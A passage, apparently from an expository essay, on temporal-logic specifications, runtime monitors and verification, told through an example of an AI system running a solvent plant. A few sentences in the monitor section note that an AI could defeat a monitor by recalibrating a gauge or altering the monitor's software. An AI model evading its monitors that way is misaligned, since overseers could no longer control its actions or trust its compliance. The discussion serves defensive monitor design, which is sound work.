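| S₂ | routine readings forever | never | the solvent drains into an aquifer that nobody samples |
| S₄ | any finite number of routine readings, then a warning signal forever | eventually, with no limit on the delay | cracks in the rock hold the solvent for an unknown but finite time |

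If nobody pumps, the town's own well belongs with S₁. To find the smallest D, one looks for two traces with the same observations, one with a fault and one without. Suppose the tank leaks in year 1 and the solvent takes the full 12 years to arrive. Up to year 12, the samples are the same as those from a plant that never leaked, so the system is not 11-diagnosable. In year 13 the solvent has certainly arrived, so the system is 12-diagnosable. For finite-state models, an algorithm can do this search in polynomial time if D is written in unary, as a string of D marks.

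Detection is guaranteed within twelve years, but that is far too long for a town that has three years to pump. Diagnosability measures how long detection takes, and the town also has to compare that with the time until the point of no return. If a test borehole beside the tank showed every leak within a year, the town would still have at least two years to pump.

Bollig proves that D-diagnosability also lets an observer rule out past faults. If the system has had no fault, the observer always knows that there was none up to D steps ago. If the well is the only evidence, clean water in year 20 shows that the tank did not leak in any year up to year 8, but not whether it leaked in years 9 to 20. The longer the onset delay, the longer the recent period that a clean record leaves uncertain.

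With S₂, waiting longer doesn't help, because the traces with and without a fault look the same forever. Bollig uses a system of the same form to illustrate opacity, a security requirement that an observer should never be able to learn a secret. Even if nobody is trying to hide a leak of this kind, the town can detect it only by observing something else, such as the second aquifer.

Sometimes a gap in the data can reveal the fault. In S₃, another of Bollig's systems, the routine reading is missing at the moment of the fault, and an observer who counts the steps notices at once. At the plant, a leak that knocks out the level gauge for a day would be easy to detect if somebody expects a reading every day. A monitor that changes its verdict only when new data arrive can't react to a missing reading. Bollig points out that a diagnoser working in real time may therefore need a timeout.

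S₄ gives the least useful kind of assurance. Every leak is eventually detected, but for every number D, some leak goes undetected for more than D years. Even after a thousand clean years, the chemist can't rule out a leak in year 1. This can happen only because of the liveness assumption that the solvent eventually arrives. Bollig notes that in a finite-state model without such an assumption, eventual detection implies detection within some fixed limit.

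Dividing the observations among several people creates a further problem. Suppose a leak always drains into either the north well or the south well within a year, and each well has its own chemist, but the two never communicate. Whenever there is a leak, one of them will find it. But neither can conclude from her own clean samples that there was no leak, because the solvent may have gone to the other well. With a single observer, being able to detect every fault within a time limit is equivalent to being able to rule out faults after that limit. Bollig shows that with several observers, neither ability implies the other.

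### What a monitor can enforce by halting the system

A monitor may also be able to intervene. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors that watch a system step by step and shut it down when it is about to break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

1. The monitor sees one run of the system, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or violates by itself. This excludes the no-earlier rule, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the plant.
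2. The monitor can't see the future, and the run could end at any moment. If the history so far breaks the rule, the monitor can't let it pass in the hope that a later event will put things right.
3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a customer has paid, the monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver. It can't force a delivery, because the seller may stop. Similarly, after a leak, a monitor at the plant could forbid the AI system to do anything except pump, but the system could still obey by doing nothing while the solvent sinks into the ground.

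A halting monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a finite record can show a violation, but halting the system doesn't prevent one, since "the passage of time cannot be stopped". If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the system before the last permitted step. The plant could likewise have a rule that somebody pumps before the next three batches of solvent are finished. A monitor can enforce that by stopping production, but the solvent already in the ground will keep moving and reach the well anyway.

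### Events a monitor can prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) turned this observation into an exact condition. It divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by halting the system, and ones the monitor can only observe, such as clock ticks. One rule in the paper forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking the login that would violate it. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this one, because the violation occurs at the fourth clock tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

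Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold. The main one is that every violating history, finite or infinite, has a prefix that ends with a controllable event and has no permitted continuation. An algorithm must also be able to decide which finite histories can still be part of a permitted run, and the empty history must be permitted.

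The main condition fails for G ¬c. Suppose the well becomes contaminated in year 10. Every earlier history still has a permitted continuation, so the first bad prefix ends with the contamination itself. G ¬c is therefore monitorable, but a monitor that waits for a bad prefix can only record the harm. Halting the plant then would stop production but leave the water contaminated.

Using the world model moves the violation to an earlier date but doesn't make it preventable. If the town rewrites the requirement so that it is violated as soon as contamination is inevitable, the violation comes at the end of year 4, once another year has passed without pumping, and a halting monitor can't prevent that either.

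The next candidate is G ¬r, which forbids leaks. If corrosion can open the tank, a leak is also an event that the monitor can only observe. Suppose instead that the tank leaks only when the AI system overfills it. The command to open the inlet valve is then a controllable event, and the town can require that

the AI system never opens the inlet valve while the tank is above its safe level.

Every violation of the valve rule ends with a command that the monitor can intercept before the valve moves. If the safe level leaves enough room for whatever one command lets in, preventing overfilling prevents leaks, and so prevents contamination from the plant. Enforcing the rule therefore also ensures G ¬c relative to the model. The monitor doesn't need to sample the well, and the onset delay doesn't matter.

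Security engineers already check this distinction automatically. BPFence attaches its rules to points in the Linux kernel. At some of these points, the tool runs before an operation takes effect and can deny it. At others, it runs afterwards and can only raise an alert, so the compiler rejects any rule that calls for blocking there. In Galletta's main example, an attacker reads a secret login key, connects to another machine and then runs a command there. Each step looks harmless on its own, so the tool records the first two and kills the process when it attempts the third. A similar compiler for the plant would reject "block contamination of the well" and accept "block the inlet valve above the safe level".

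The same check is possible for specifications in general, although it can require a lot of computation. Basin and colleagues show that deciding whether a halting monitor can enforce a rule is PSPACE-complete for rules given as finite automata and EXPSPACE-complete for rules in their temporal logic with time limits. If the rule is enforceable, their method also constructs the monitor.

### A monitor that can start the pump

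If corrosion can cause leaks, controlling the valve isn't enough, and the monitor must also be able to cause events. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, study monitors that can both halt a program and insert actions into its run. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies enforcement to the European Union's data protection law, labels each event by whether a monitor can observe, cause or suppress it.

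A monitor that can observe leaks and start the pump can enforce the rule that somebody pumps within three years of each leak, which no halting monitor can do. If nobody else has started the pump by year 4, the monitor starts it. Under the model, this keeps the well clean even though the monitor cannot prevent the leak or stop time from passing.

The work on data protection also defines a stricter standard, transparent enforcement, in which the monitor intervenes only when the rule would otherwise be violated. This is attractive for software because the monitor leaves compliant programs alone. At the plant, a transparent monitor would wait through years 2 and 3 in case the crew starts the pump, and act only in year 4. If the pump then fails to start, there is no time left to repair it. The town would do better to give up transparency and have the monitor start the pump as soon as it detects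 a leak, even if this sometimes duplicates work the crew was about to do.

The monitor also has to detect the leak in time. If it detects every leak within D years and can start the pump at once, D must be at most 3. The borehole beside the tank meets this limit, with D = 1, but the well does not, with D = 12. For a leak of the S₂ kind, the monitor never detects that pumping is needed. For a leak of the S₄ kind, it may detect this too late, and nobody can say in advance how late.

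| Requirement | Powers of the monitor | Can it enforce the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| The well is never contaminated, checked at the well | halt the plant | no, it can only observe contamination |
| Somebody pumps within three years of each leak | halt the plant | no, it can't stop the calendar |
| Somebody pumps within three years of each leak | start the pump, and learn of each leak within three years | yes |
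| The inlet valve never opens above the safe level | block the command | yes |

### The cost of an enforceable substitute

The valve rule is even stricter than G ¬r, since overfilling the tank might not always cause a leak. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but may forbid harmless runs. The strictest possible rule forbids everything, which would leave the town with an idle plant again. Choosing the safe level therefore partly means deciding how much solvent the town is willing to give up.

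The substitute must also cover every way the harm can happen. Schneider illustrates this with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the rule works only if the definition of "send" includes them all. At the plant, the monitor must intercept commands to every valve and hose through which solvent can enter the tank. It must also read the true level, because an AI system that can recalibrate the level gauge could overfill the tank while every command appeared to comply.

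Finally, the system must not be able to alter the monitor. Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to change the monitor's stored state, because it could otherwise defeat the enforcement. The valve controller at the plant therefore needs its own hardware or equally strong isolation, and the AI system should have no permission to update the controller's software.

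## Can the unlimited claim be proved before deployment?

Before the plant opens, the owners can try to prove that the well stays clean in every course of events the world model allows, rather than relying only on a monitor. They can do this without simulating unlimited time, by showing that no single year can turn a safe situation into an unsafe one.

### One check for every year

Suppose corrosion can make the tank leak in any year, a test borehole reveals each leak within a year, and an AI system controls the pump. A leak has age 0 in the year it happens. The AI system runs the pump whenever an unpumped leak reaches age 2. Pumping removes all the solvent that leaked in earlier years, but none that leaks in the year of pumping.

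Simulation can't settle whether this controller keeps the well clean forever. Each year either has a leak or doesn't, so 50 years allow about 10¹⁵ patterns of leaks, and simulating them all would still say nothing about year 51. The invariant rule avoids this. To prove G ¬c, one looks for a condition I on states such that:

1. I holds in every initial state.
2. If I holds in one year, it also holds in the next, whatever step the model and the controller allow.
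3. No state that satisfies I has a contaminated well.

By induction, I then holds every year, so the well is never contaminated. For the plant, let I be "no unpumped leak is older than 2 years". The table shows the check of condition 2, with ages counted before any pumping that year.

| Oldest unpumped leak this year | Controller | Oldest unpumped leak next year |
|---|---|---|
| none | waits | none, or age 0 after a new leak |
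| age 0 | waits | age 1 |
| age 1 | waits | age 2 |
| age 2 | pumps | none, age 0 or age 1 |

Condition 1 holds if the ground is free of solvent when the plant opens. Condition 3 holds because, in the model, solvent reaches the well only if nobody pumps it out within 3 years. These four rows cover all future years, and none of them depends on the onset delay.

The requirement itself would not work as the invariant. "The well is clean" meets conditions 1 and 3 but fails condition 2, because a well can be clean this year and contaminated the next if an unpumped leak is 11 years old. The controller never lets a leak get that old, but "the well is clean" doesn't rule it out. When harm is delayed, the invariant has to describe the early stages of the harm, which the requirement may leave out.

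Invariants often need further strengthening. Suppose the pump sometimes fails, but never two years in a row, and the controller tries again after a failure. A leak can now reach age 3, when pumping still helps. "No unpumped leak is older than 3 years" is true in every year, but it fails condition 2 because it allows a year in which a leak is 3 years old and the pump fails. The proof works once we add "and if a leak is 3 years old, the pump failed last year", since the pump must then work this year. If the pump can fail any number of times in a row, G ¬c is false in the model, so no invariant can prove it.

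### Why liveness takes a different proof

An invariant can't show that the owners ever decommission the plant, because they could postpone the closure every year, and each year would look as acceptable as the one before. Alpern and Schneider explain why using Büchi automata, which accept a trace if they pass through a marked position infinitely often. A deterministic machine rejects a trace only if it reaches a point where it has no move or eventually stays among unmarked positions forever. An invariant rules out a missing move. Showing that the machine doesn't stay among unmarked positions forever requires a variant function, such as a natural number that stays above 0 and falls with every step while the machine is there. Since a natural number can't fall forever, the machine must eventually leave.

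The machine for "no contamination until decommissioning", (¬c) U d, stays in the unmarked position "waiting" until the plant closes, and has no move if contamination comes first. Suppose the plant has a 40-year licence that nobody can renew. The invariant about leaks shows that contamination never comes first. The variant function is the number of years left on the licence, which falls by one each year until the owners have to close the plant.

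In a machine for a safety property, every position can be marked, so the proof never needs a variant function. A machine for a liveness property always has a move, so the proof relies mainly on the variant function. It still needs invariants to show that the function's value falls. One invariant here is that nobody ever extends the licence.

A proof that something eventually happens may also give a time limit. The licence has 40 years left at the start, so the plant closes within 40 years. The proof gives no time limit if the variant function has no fixed starting value, as when an unknown amount of solvent shrinks by at least a litre a year.

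Proving that civilisation recovers from every collapse would require identifying a quantity that falls every year between the collapse and the recovery. One candidate is the number of essential technologies that survivors still have to rediscover. But survivors can also forget technologies, and a model in which the number always falls would assume most of what the proof is supposed to establish.

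### Searching a finite model

If the model has finitely many states, a model checker can compute an invariant, so nobody has to guess one. This program starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds every state the model can reach in one more step, until there are no new states to add. With the reliable pump, it starts with "no leak" and "age 0", adds "age 1", then "age 2", and then stops. No step leads out of the resulting set, so the set is an invariant, and the program only has to confirm that it contains no contaminated state. A check that stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not new states are still appearing, can't rule out contamination in later years.

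Liveness can also be checked on a model with finitely many states, even though a violation of "the owners eventually decommission the plant" has no last step. An infinite trace through finitely many states must repeat a state, so if the model allows any violation of F d, it allows one shaped like a lasso, with a beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever and no decommissioning in either part. In *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking to Find Shortest Counterexamples*, Schuppan (2006) uses this fact to turn the liveness question into a safety question. He introduced the method in an earlier paper with Armin Biere and Cyrille Artho.

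The translation adds a second copy of the model's variables. At some moment the extended model saves its current state in the copy, and the model checker tries every possible moment. A flag called "looped" becomes true when the saved state recurs, and a flag called "live" becomes true once the plant has closed. F d holds in the original model exactly when

G (looped → live)

holds in the extended one. If the owners can renew the licence, for example, the model can return to "running, 40 years left, no leak" without ever having closed the plant. The model checker finds this loop and reports a finite history that ends when the state recurs.

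This method roughly squares the number of states, so a model with 1,000 states becomes one with about a million. The number of rounds in the search grows only by a small constant factor. Schuppan found the overhead acceptable in experiments, and the method sometimes refuted false claims faster than the standard one.

Schuppan also considers counting steps. A run that takes as many steps as the model has states must repeat a state. In a finite model, "eventually" is therefore equivalent to a sufficiently long deadline. For realistic models, that deadline is usually far too long to be practical.

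F d still has no bad prefix in the 1985 sense. A repeated state is conclusive only because the model's state contains everything that can affect the model's future. If the real plant's records from year 41 match those from year 1, the owners can still close it in year 42. The loop shows that the model permits them to run the plant forever, which refutes a guarantee of closure but doesn't predict what they will do. The argument also requires finitely many states. A model that records the total solvent produced since opening may never repeat a state, although Schuppan extends the translation to some infinite models, including timed automata, which have clocks.

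### Searching for bad prefixes

Safety properties can be more complicated than G ¬c. The standard method for checking a temporal formula looks for bad cycles, even when the formula expresses a safety property. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, note that this search is often infeasible and propose looking for bad prefixes instead. Their automaton reads finite histories and raises an alarm at a bad prefix. The model checker runs it alongside the model and checks that no reachable state raises the alarm. This reduces every safety property to an invariant, "there has been no alarm", and a failed check produces a finite history that an engineer can study. For the rule that somebody pumps within three years of each leak, the automaton only needs to track the age of the oldest unpumped leak.

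Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton tight if it recognises every bad prefix. Such an automaton can be enormous. To adapt their example to the plant, suppose every batch of solvent has a code of n binary digits, and the batch immediately after the first inspection must have a new code. If all 2ⁿ codes have already been used when the inspector arrives, the rule is certain to fail, so the history up to the inspection is a bad prefix. To recognise this, the automaton has to record which codes have appeared, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes. With 3 digits that is 256 sets, and with 5 digits it is more than 4 billion. The formula for the rule grows only with the square of n.

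A much smaller automaton can wait for the next batch and raise the alarm if that batch's code is a repeat or if no batch follows. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton fine if it catches at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, though not necessarily the earliest. For most formulas used in practice, a fine automaton is no harder to construct than the automaton that standard methods already use, which is at most exponential in the length of the formula.

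This is true even of some formulas whose wording obscures what they require. "The tank never leaks, unless next year the well is both clean and contaminated" means the same as "the tank never leaks", because the well can't be both. A leak violates it immediately. An automaton that follows the wording may need another year to detect the violation, so it is fine but not tight. The exceptions are formulas that Kupferman and Vardi call pathological, for which some violating traces have no prefix that explains the violation in terms of the formula's parts. Their method can detect such a formula and suggest that the user rewrite it.

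Earlier work left open whether every safety formula has a fine automaton of manageable size. In *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Lampert proved that a size exponential in the formula's length is always enough. Their construction takes the automaton for the negated formula, which accepts the violating traces, and counts its visits to marked positions. If a trace satisfying the formula could begin with a history that produces very many such visits, an automaton for the formula could read the same history, and after enough visits the two automata would return to the same pair of positions. Repeating the part of the history between the two occurrences of that pair forever would give a trace that both automata accept, so it would both satisfy and violate the formula. A history that produces enough visits must therefore be a bad prefix. Ignoring constants,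 about a thousand positions are enough for a formula of length 10, instead of 2¹⁰²⁴.

A late alarm from a fine automaton doesn't matter before deployment, because the model checker examines every complete trace and finds a violation whether the alarm comes in year 4 or year 10. Kupferman and Vardi say that in practice a fine automaton gives almost all the benefits of a tight one. For a monitor at a working plant, however, a six-year delay could make the harm impossible to prevent.

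### What no algorithm can decide

These methods need a finite model or an invariant that somebody has found. No method works for every program. In 1953 Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

No algorithm can tell, for every possible controller of the plant, whether it ever releases solvent. For any program Q, an engineer could write a controller that keeps all the valves shut while it runs Q as a side calculation, and drains the tank into the ground when Q finishes. This controller releases solvent if and only if Q finishes, so an algorithm that worked for every controller could also tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

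Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI systems. They assume a judge function, which takes an input and the system's output, and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. No algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe, as the four-row table did for one controller. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems so that a proof is possible, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards.

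A real computer has finite memory, so in principle an exhaustive search can always decide such questions. But a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 states, which is too many to search. Melo and colleagues want limits that keep the problem tractable, and suggest something like 2^80 steps.

### Does halting limit the harm?

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components that provably halt, using operations that preserve this property. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If its input has L bits, one could in principle use the judge to check all 2ᴸ inputs, but this is infeasible for large L. A method that needs less computation is to run the judge on each output during use and replace any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts.

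A language model is guaranteed to halt if its developers stop it after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that keeps calling the model in a loop may never halt. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a global step counter, or an internal parameter that drives the whole system into a final state. They also suggest scoring the system by U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is the cost of running for time t, which eventually exceeds any reward. They say that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee it.

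Halting limits how long the system computes, but not how long its effects last. Suppose the tank leaks in year 4 and the AI system halts permanently at the end of year 5. Under its rule, it would have started the pump in year 6. If nobody else starts it by year 7, the solvent reaches the well between year 12 and year 16. In the model, halting therefore causes harm that a controller running forever would prevent.

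The designers could allow the system to halt only when the tank is empty and there is no solvent in the ground, or when somebody else has taken over the pump. The invariant would then still hold after the halt. But the designers would also have to prove that the system eventually reaches such a state, which requires a variant function. A penalty for running time doesn't solve this problem, because the system scores higher by stopping before a slow clean-up is finished, unless the reward counts contamination that arrives after it stops.

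The same difficulty applies to the judge. It can decide at once whether the inlet valve stays shut above the safe level, but to decide whether an output will ever contaminate the well, it needs a world model that extends far past the halt. An AI system might also write a second program, send it to another company and then halt. The judge would then have to predict what the second program does, and Rice's theorem applies to that question if the program can be arbitrary. Dalrymple and colleagues list provably time-limited AI hardware among their programme's near-term goals, but such hardware would also limit only the computation.

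### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises a different objection to the halting proposal. Halting makes one fixed, finite system checkable, but a system that modifies itself may later take a different form, so the guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide which statements of first-order logic hold in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita adds that even a single finite system can be too complex to check in practice.

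Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that can decide, for any given statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. We can still prove particular statements of this kind, and the town needs the answer to only one. Suppose a plant has N tanks, each with its own pump and the controller described above. The four-row table then proves, for every N, that no tank ever has an unpumped leak older than 2 years.

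Gumbau Mezquita considers self-modifying programs, where a rule Φ turns each version of a program into the next. Under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status stays the same after the next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the present one is, and that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

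This conclusion doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modified program can answer at most the input 0. The next version is therefore never safe. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary present version is safe, but anyone who knows that the present version is safe can correctly predict that the next one won't be.

A proof can also continue to apply while the system changes. Suppose the plant's AI system may rewrite its production schedule every night, but an installer accepts a new version only with a proof that the version still pumps out every leak by age 2. A simple program can check such a proof. "The installed version follows the pumping rule" is then an invariant of the series of updates, because it holds at the start and every accepted update preserves it. However, the installer also rejects safe versions for which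 nobody has found a proof. The argument requires that no version can alter the installer.

### What the proof assumes about the future

The four-row table covers every year only because the model describes every year by the same rules. Each condition of the invariant rule depends on an assumption about the real plant that could be wrong. If an earlier factory left solvent in the ground, condition 1 fails. If the pump wears out in year 30, condition 2 fails. If a series of dry decades changes groundwater flow so that pumping helps for only one year, condition 3 fails, and the invariant still holds but no longer protects the well.

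Dalrymple and colleagues write that the inputs to an AI system are "likely to naturally shift over time", so good results in today's tests may not carry over. They add that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. This is one reason they prefer proofs based on a world model. But such a proof covers only the changes that the model allows. They acknowledge that a model's assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and conclude that people should be able to audit the model or monitor the relevant parts of it while the system runs.

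Some parts of a model stay accurate longer than others. The most ambitious models that Dalrymple and colleagues consider are ones that a verifier has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Those laws should be the same in year 1,000. But physics alone doesn't determine where the clay lies under the town or whether a given molecule is toxic to people. Such facts have to come from observation, and some of them change.

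For human behaviour, they suggest a model that permits a range of actions without predicting which will happen. The pumping proof already treats the production schedule this way, since it holds whatever the crew decides to produce. But the proof fails if the range also includes switching off the pump for good, so it has to assume that nobody will ever do that.

The proof therefore also assumes a "never" claim, that the world never takes a step the model forbids. One forbidden step refutes this assumption, but no finite record can confirm it. The owners still gain something by exchanging the original claim for this one, because a pump that leaves solvent behind contradicts the model in the year it runs, long before any solvent reaches the well. They may have good evidence that the pump and the groundwater will behave as modelled for the next 30 years, but none about the year 3000.

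## What does a time limit change in a specification?

A time limit makes a promise stronger but a prohibition weaker. "Somebody pumps out the leak within 3 years" requires more than "somebody eventually pumps out the leak", while "the well stays clean for 5 years" requires less than "the well stays clean". Both limits make a requirement easier to check, but only the limit on the promise also protects the town better.

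### Metric temporal logic

So far the plant has had one state per year, and a window such as [0,3] has counted states. Real leaks can happen at any moment. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans proposed in 1990, can describe such events. Its formulas are true or false of timed traces. Alur, Feder and Henzinger (1996), in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, pair each state of a trace with an interval of time:

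(s₀, I₀), (s₁, I₁), (s₂, I₂), …

The first interval starts at time 0, each later interval starts where the one before it ends, and every moment belongs to some interval. An interval can be a single moment, which is useful for recording an instantaneous event such as the pump starting.

In MTL, every temporal operator can carry an interval I. At time t:

- F_I p holds if p holds at some time t′ with t′ − t in I.
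- G_I p holds if p holds at every time t′ with t′ − t in I.
- p U_I q holds if q holds at some time t′ with t′ − t in I, and p holds at every moment between t and t′.

An operator without an interval has the window [0,∞), so ordinary temporal logic is a special case. *A Survey of Classical, Real-Time, and Time-Bounded Verification* (Ouaknine, 2012) gives the example G (pedal → F[5,10] brake), which requires braking between 5 and 10 time units after each press of the pedal. The plant's world model contains a rule of the same form, under which F[8,12] c holds at the moment of a leak if nobody pumps it out in time.

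### A window on the calendar or a window after each leak

Suppose the town limits its ban on contamination to T years. The formula G[0,T] ¬c has a calendar window, which starts when the plant opens and covers the same years whatever happens. Under the formula G (r → G[0,T] ¬c), a new window starts at every leak.

Neither requirement implies the other. Let T be 12, and suppose the tank leaks in year 30 and the solvent reaches the well in year 40. The first formula permits this because the calendar window closed in year 12. The second forbids it because the window for this leak runs from year 30 to year 42. Now suppose the tank never leaks, but solvent left behind by an earlier factory reaches the well in year 6. The first formula forbids this, and the second permits it because no leak has started a window.

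When each leak starts its own window, harm from one leak can also fall within the window of another. Let T be 5, and suppose the tank leaks in year 1 and again in year 9. The solvent from the first leak arrives in year 10. The window for that leak closed in year 6, but year 10 falls within the window for the second leak, so the trace violates the rule. Without the second leak, the rule would have permitted the same contamination. The formula refers only to the order and timing of events, not to which leak the solvent came from.

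### Why the two kinds of limit work in opposite directions

The asymmetry between promises and prohibitions follows directly from the definitions. Let I and J be two windows, with I contained in J.

1. Suppose F_I p holds at time t. Then p holds at some t′ with t′ − t in I. Since t′ − t is also in J, F_J p holds at t.
2. Suppose G_J p holds at time t. Then p holds at every t′ with t′ − t in J. These include every t′ with t′ − t in I, so G_I p holds at t.

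Taking J to be unlimited time gives

F[0,3] k ⇒ F k and G ¬c ⇒ G[0,5] ¬c.

Neither implication works in reverse. Pumping 50 years after the leak satisfies F k but not F[0,3] k. A well that first becomes contaminated in year 10 satisfies G[0,5] ¬c but not G ¬c.

An automated designer may well use the freedom left by a promise with no time limit. Heim and Dimitrova's *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* describes a controller for the front door of an office building. The door must be locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and it must eventually open if there is a fire. A program that builds controllers from specifications can satisfy all of these requirements with a door that stays locked during a night fire and opens in the morning. The pumping rule with no time limit gives an AI system the same freedom to act too late, and the three-year limit removes it.

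In a longer formula, whether a time limit strengthens or weakens the requirement depends on how many negations the operator is under, since each negation reverses the effect. The condition of an "if … then" counts as negated. For example, G (F c → a) requires an alarm, a, to sound whenever the well is contaminated or will be at any later time. Limiting an "eventually" strengthens it when it isn't negated, but changing F c to F[0,5] c here weakens the rule, because the alarm now has to sound only during the contamination and in the five years before it.

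A time limit also makes "until" stronger but "weak until" weaker. The formula (¬c) U[0,40] d requires the owners to decommission the plant within 40 years, with no contamination before then. It is stronger than (¬c) U d, which sets no deadline. Heim and Dimitrova define a limited weak until, which holds if p lasts throughout the window or if q occurs within the window and p lasts until then. So (¬c) W[0,40] d is weaker than (¬c) W d, because it allows contamination in year 41 while the plant is still running.

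Adding time limits to several operators can make a requirement stronger in one respect and weaker in another. An example is the change from G (r → F k) to G[0,5] (r → F[0,3] k). If the tank leaks in year 1 and somebody pumps in year 50, the trace satisfies only the first formula. If the tank first leaks in year 10 and nobody ever pumps, it satisfies only the second. So the town can't tell from a statement that the plant meets "all its requirements with time limits" whether the owners have promised more or less than before.

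### Deadlines and the passage of time

Henzinger writes that a promise with a deadline "has many characteristics of safety". The qualification is needed because the bad prefix ends only when the deadline passes. Every deadline passes in a trace with one state per year, but in timed traces this depends on the condition that every moment belongs to some interval.

Suppose we drop that condition. The tank leaks at time 1, so the deadline for pumping is time 4. Nobody ever pumps, and the state changes at times 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 and so on, each step covering half the remaining time. The trace has infinitely many states but never reaches time 4. It violates the pumping rule because k never holds. But every finite prefix ends before time 4, while somebody could still pump. The trace therefore has no bad prefix, so the rule is not a safety property without the condition.

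Computer scientists call such a trace Zeno. The definition of Alur and colleagues excludes Zeno traces. In every remaining trace, time goes beyond 4, and if nobody has pumped by then, the prefix is bad. The pumping rule is therefore a safety property relative to the progress of time.

Abadi and Lamport's *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* represents time by an ordinary variable called *now*. It treats "the message is sent by noon" as a prohibition on time passing noon unless the message has been sent. The corresponding rule for the plant is that *now* must not exceed 4 unless somebody has pumped. This rule is a safety property even if Zeno traces are allowed, but the trace above satisfies it because *now* never exceeds 4. Time must eventually pass 4 for the rule to guarantee that somebody pumps.

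This can cause a serious error in a world model. Suppose the plant has no pump, but the model includes a rule that *now* cannot go beyond 4 unless somebody has pumped. After the leak, time in the model can approach 4 but never pass it. The model therefore never reaches year 9, when the solvent would reach the well, and a verifier can prove G ¬c.

Abadi and Lamport's solution relies on machine closure, which here requires that every finite history the model allows can be continued so that time grows without limit. The history that ends with the leak can't be continued this way, which exposes the error. Another remedy they discuss is to give every action a minimum duration. That would exclude the Zeno trace, but it wouldn't repair this model, because time would stop before the deadline.

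### What a limit makes easier to check

A clean record can never confirm G ¬c, because the well could still be contaminated later. Adding the calendar window [0,5] makes the claim confirmable as well as refutable. If the well stays clean through year 5, no later event can violate G[0,5] ¬c. A window after each leak does not make the claim confirmable, because the tank could always leak again.

If every temporal operator in a formula has a finite window, a record of some fixed length is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. Adding the upper limits of nested windows gives a sufficient length. For G[0,5] (r → F[0,3] k), this is 8 years, because the formula allows a leak in year 5 to be pumped out as late as year 8.

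| Requirement | Compared with the same formula without limits | Refutable | Confirmable |
|---|---|---|---|
| G[0,5] ¬c | weaker | yes | yes |
| G (r → G[0,5] ¬c) | weaker | yes | no |
| F[0,40] d | stronger | yes | yes |
| G (r → F[0,3] k) | stronger | yes | no |
| G[0,5] (r → F[0,3] k) | neither | yes | yes |

Long deadlines can take a lot of computation to track. In discrete time, F[0,50] k means "k now, or F[0,49] k at the next step". A program that expands the formula step by step needs 51 versions, from F[0,50] k down to F[0,0] k. If the plant keeps daily records, the three-year deadline for pumping needs about 1,100 versions. Heim and Dimitrova replace them with one formula and a countdown timer. On their benchmarks with large limits, this method outperformed the leading existing tools.

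### Exact delays and undecidability

In dense time, where there is always another moment between any two, some questions about timed formulas have no general algorithm. One of them is satisfiability, the question whether any timed trace satisfies a given formula. Alur and colleagues note that formulas with an exact delay are enough to cause the problem:

G (p → F[5,5] q).

This requires every p to be followed by q exactly 5 time units later. Such formulas can describe the run of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each block of 5 time units holds events that represent the contents of the machine's memory. The formulas require each event to recur exactly 5 time units later, in the next block, apart from the changes made by one step of the computation. A block can hold any number of events because time is dense, and there can be any number of blocks because time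 is unlimited. An algorithm that decides whether such formulas are satisfiable could therefore solve the halting problem.

Alur and colleagues restore decidability by banning windows that consist of a single point. One can then write F(4.9,5.1) q, or use a narrower window, but can't require a delay of exactly 5. Satisfiability for the resulting language, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. If every window starts at 0 or has no end, the complexity falls to PSPACE, where the memory grows only polynomially.

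According to Ouaknine's survey, ordinary temporal logic without time limits is also PSPACE-complete. By this measure, "within 3 years of each leak" is no harder to handle than "eventually". The rule "contamination comes 8 to 12 years after the leak" sets both a minimum and a maximum delay, so it needs full MITL.

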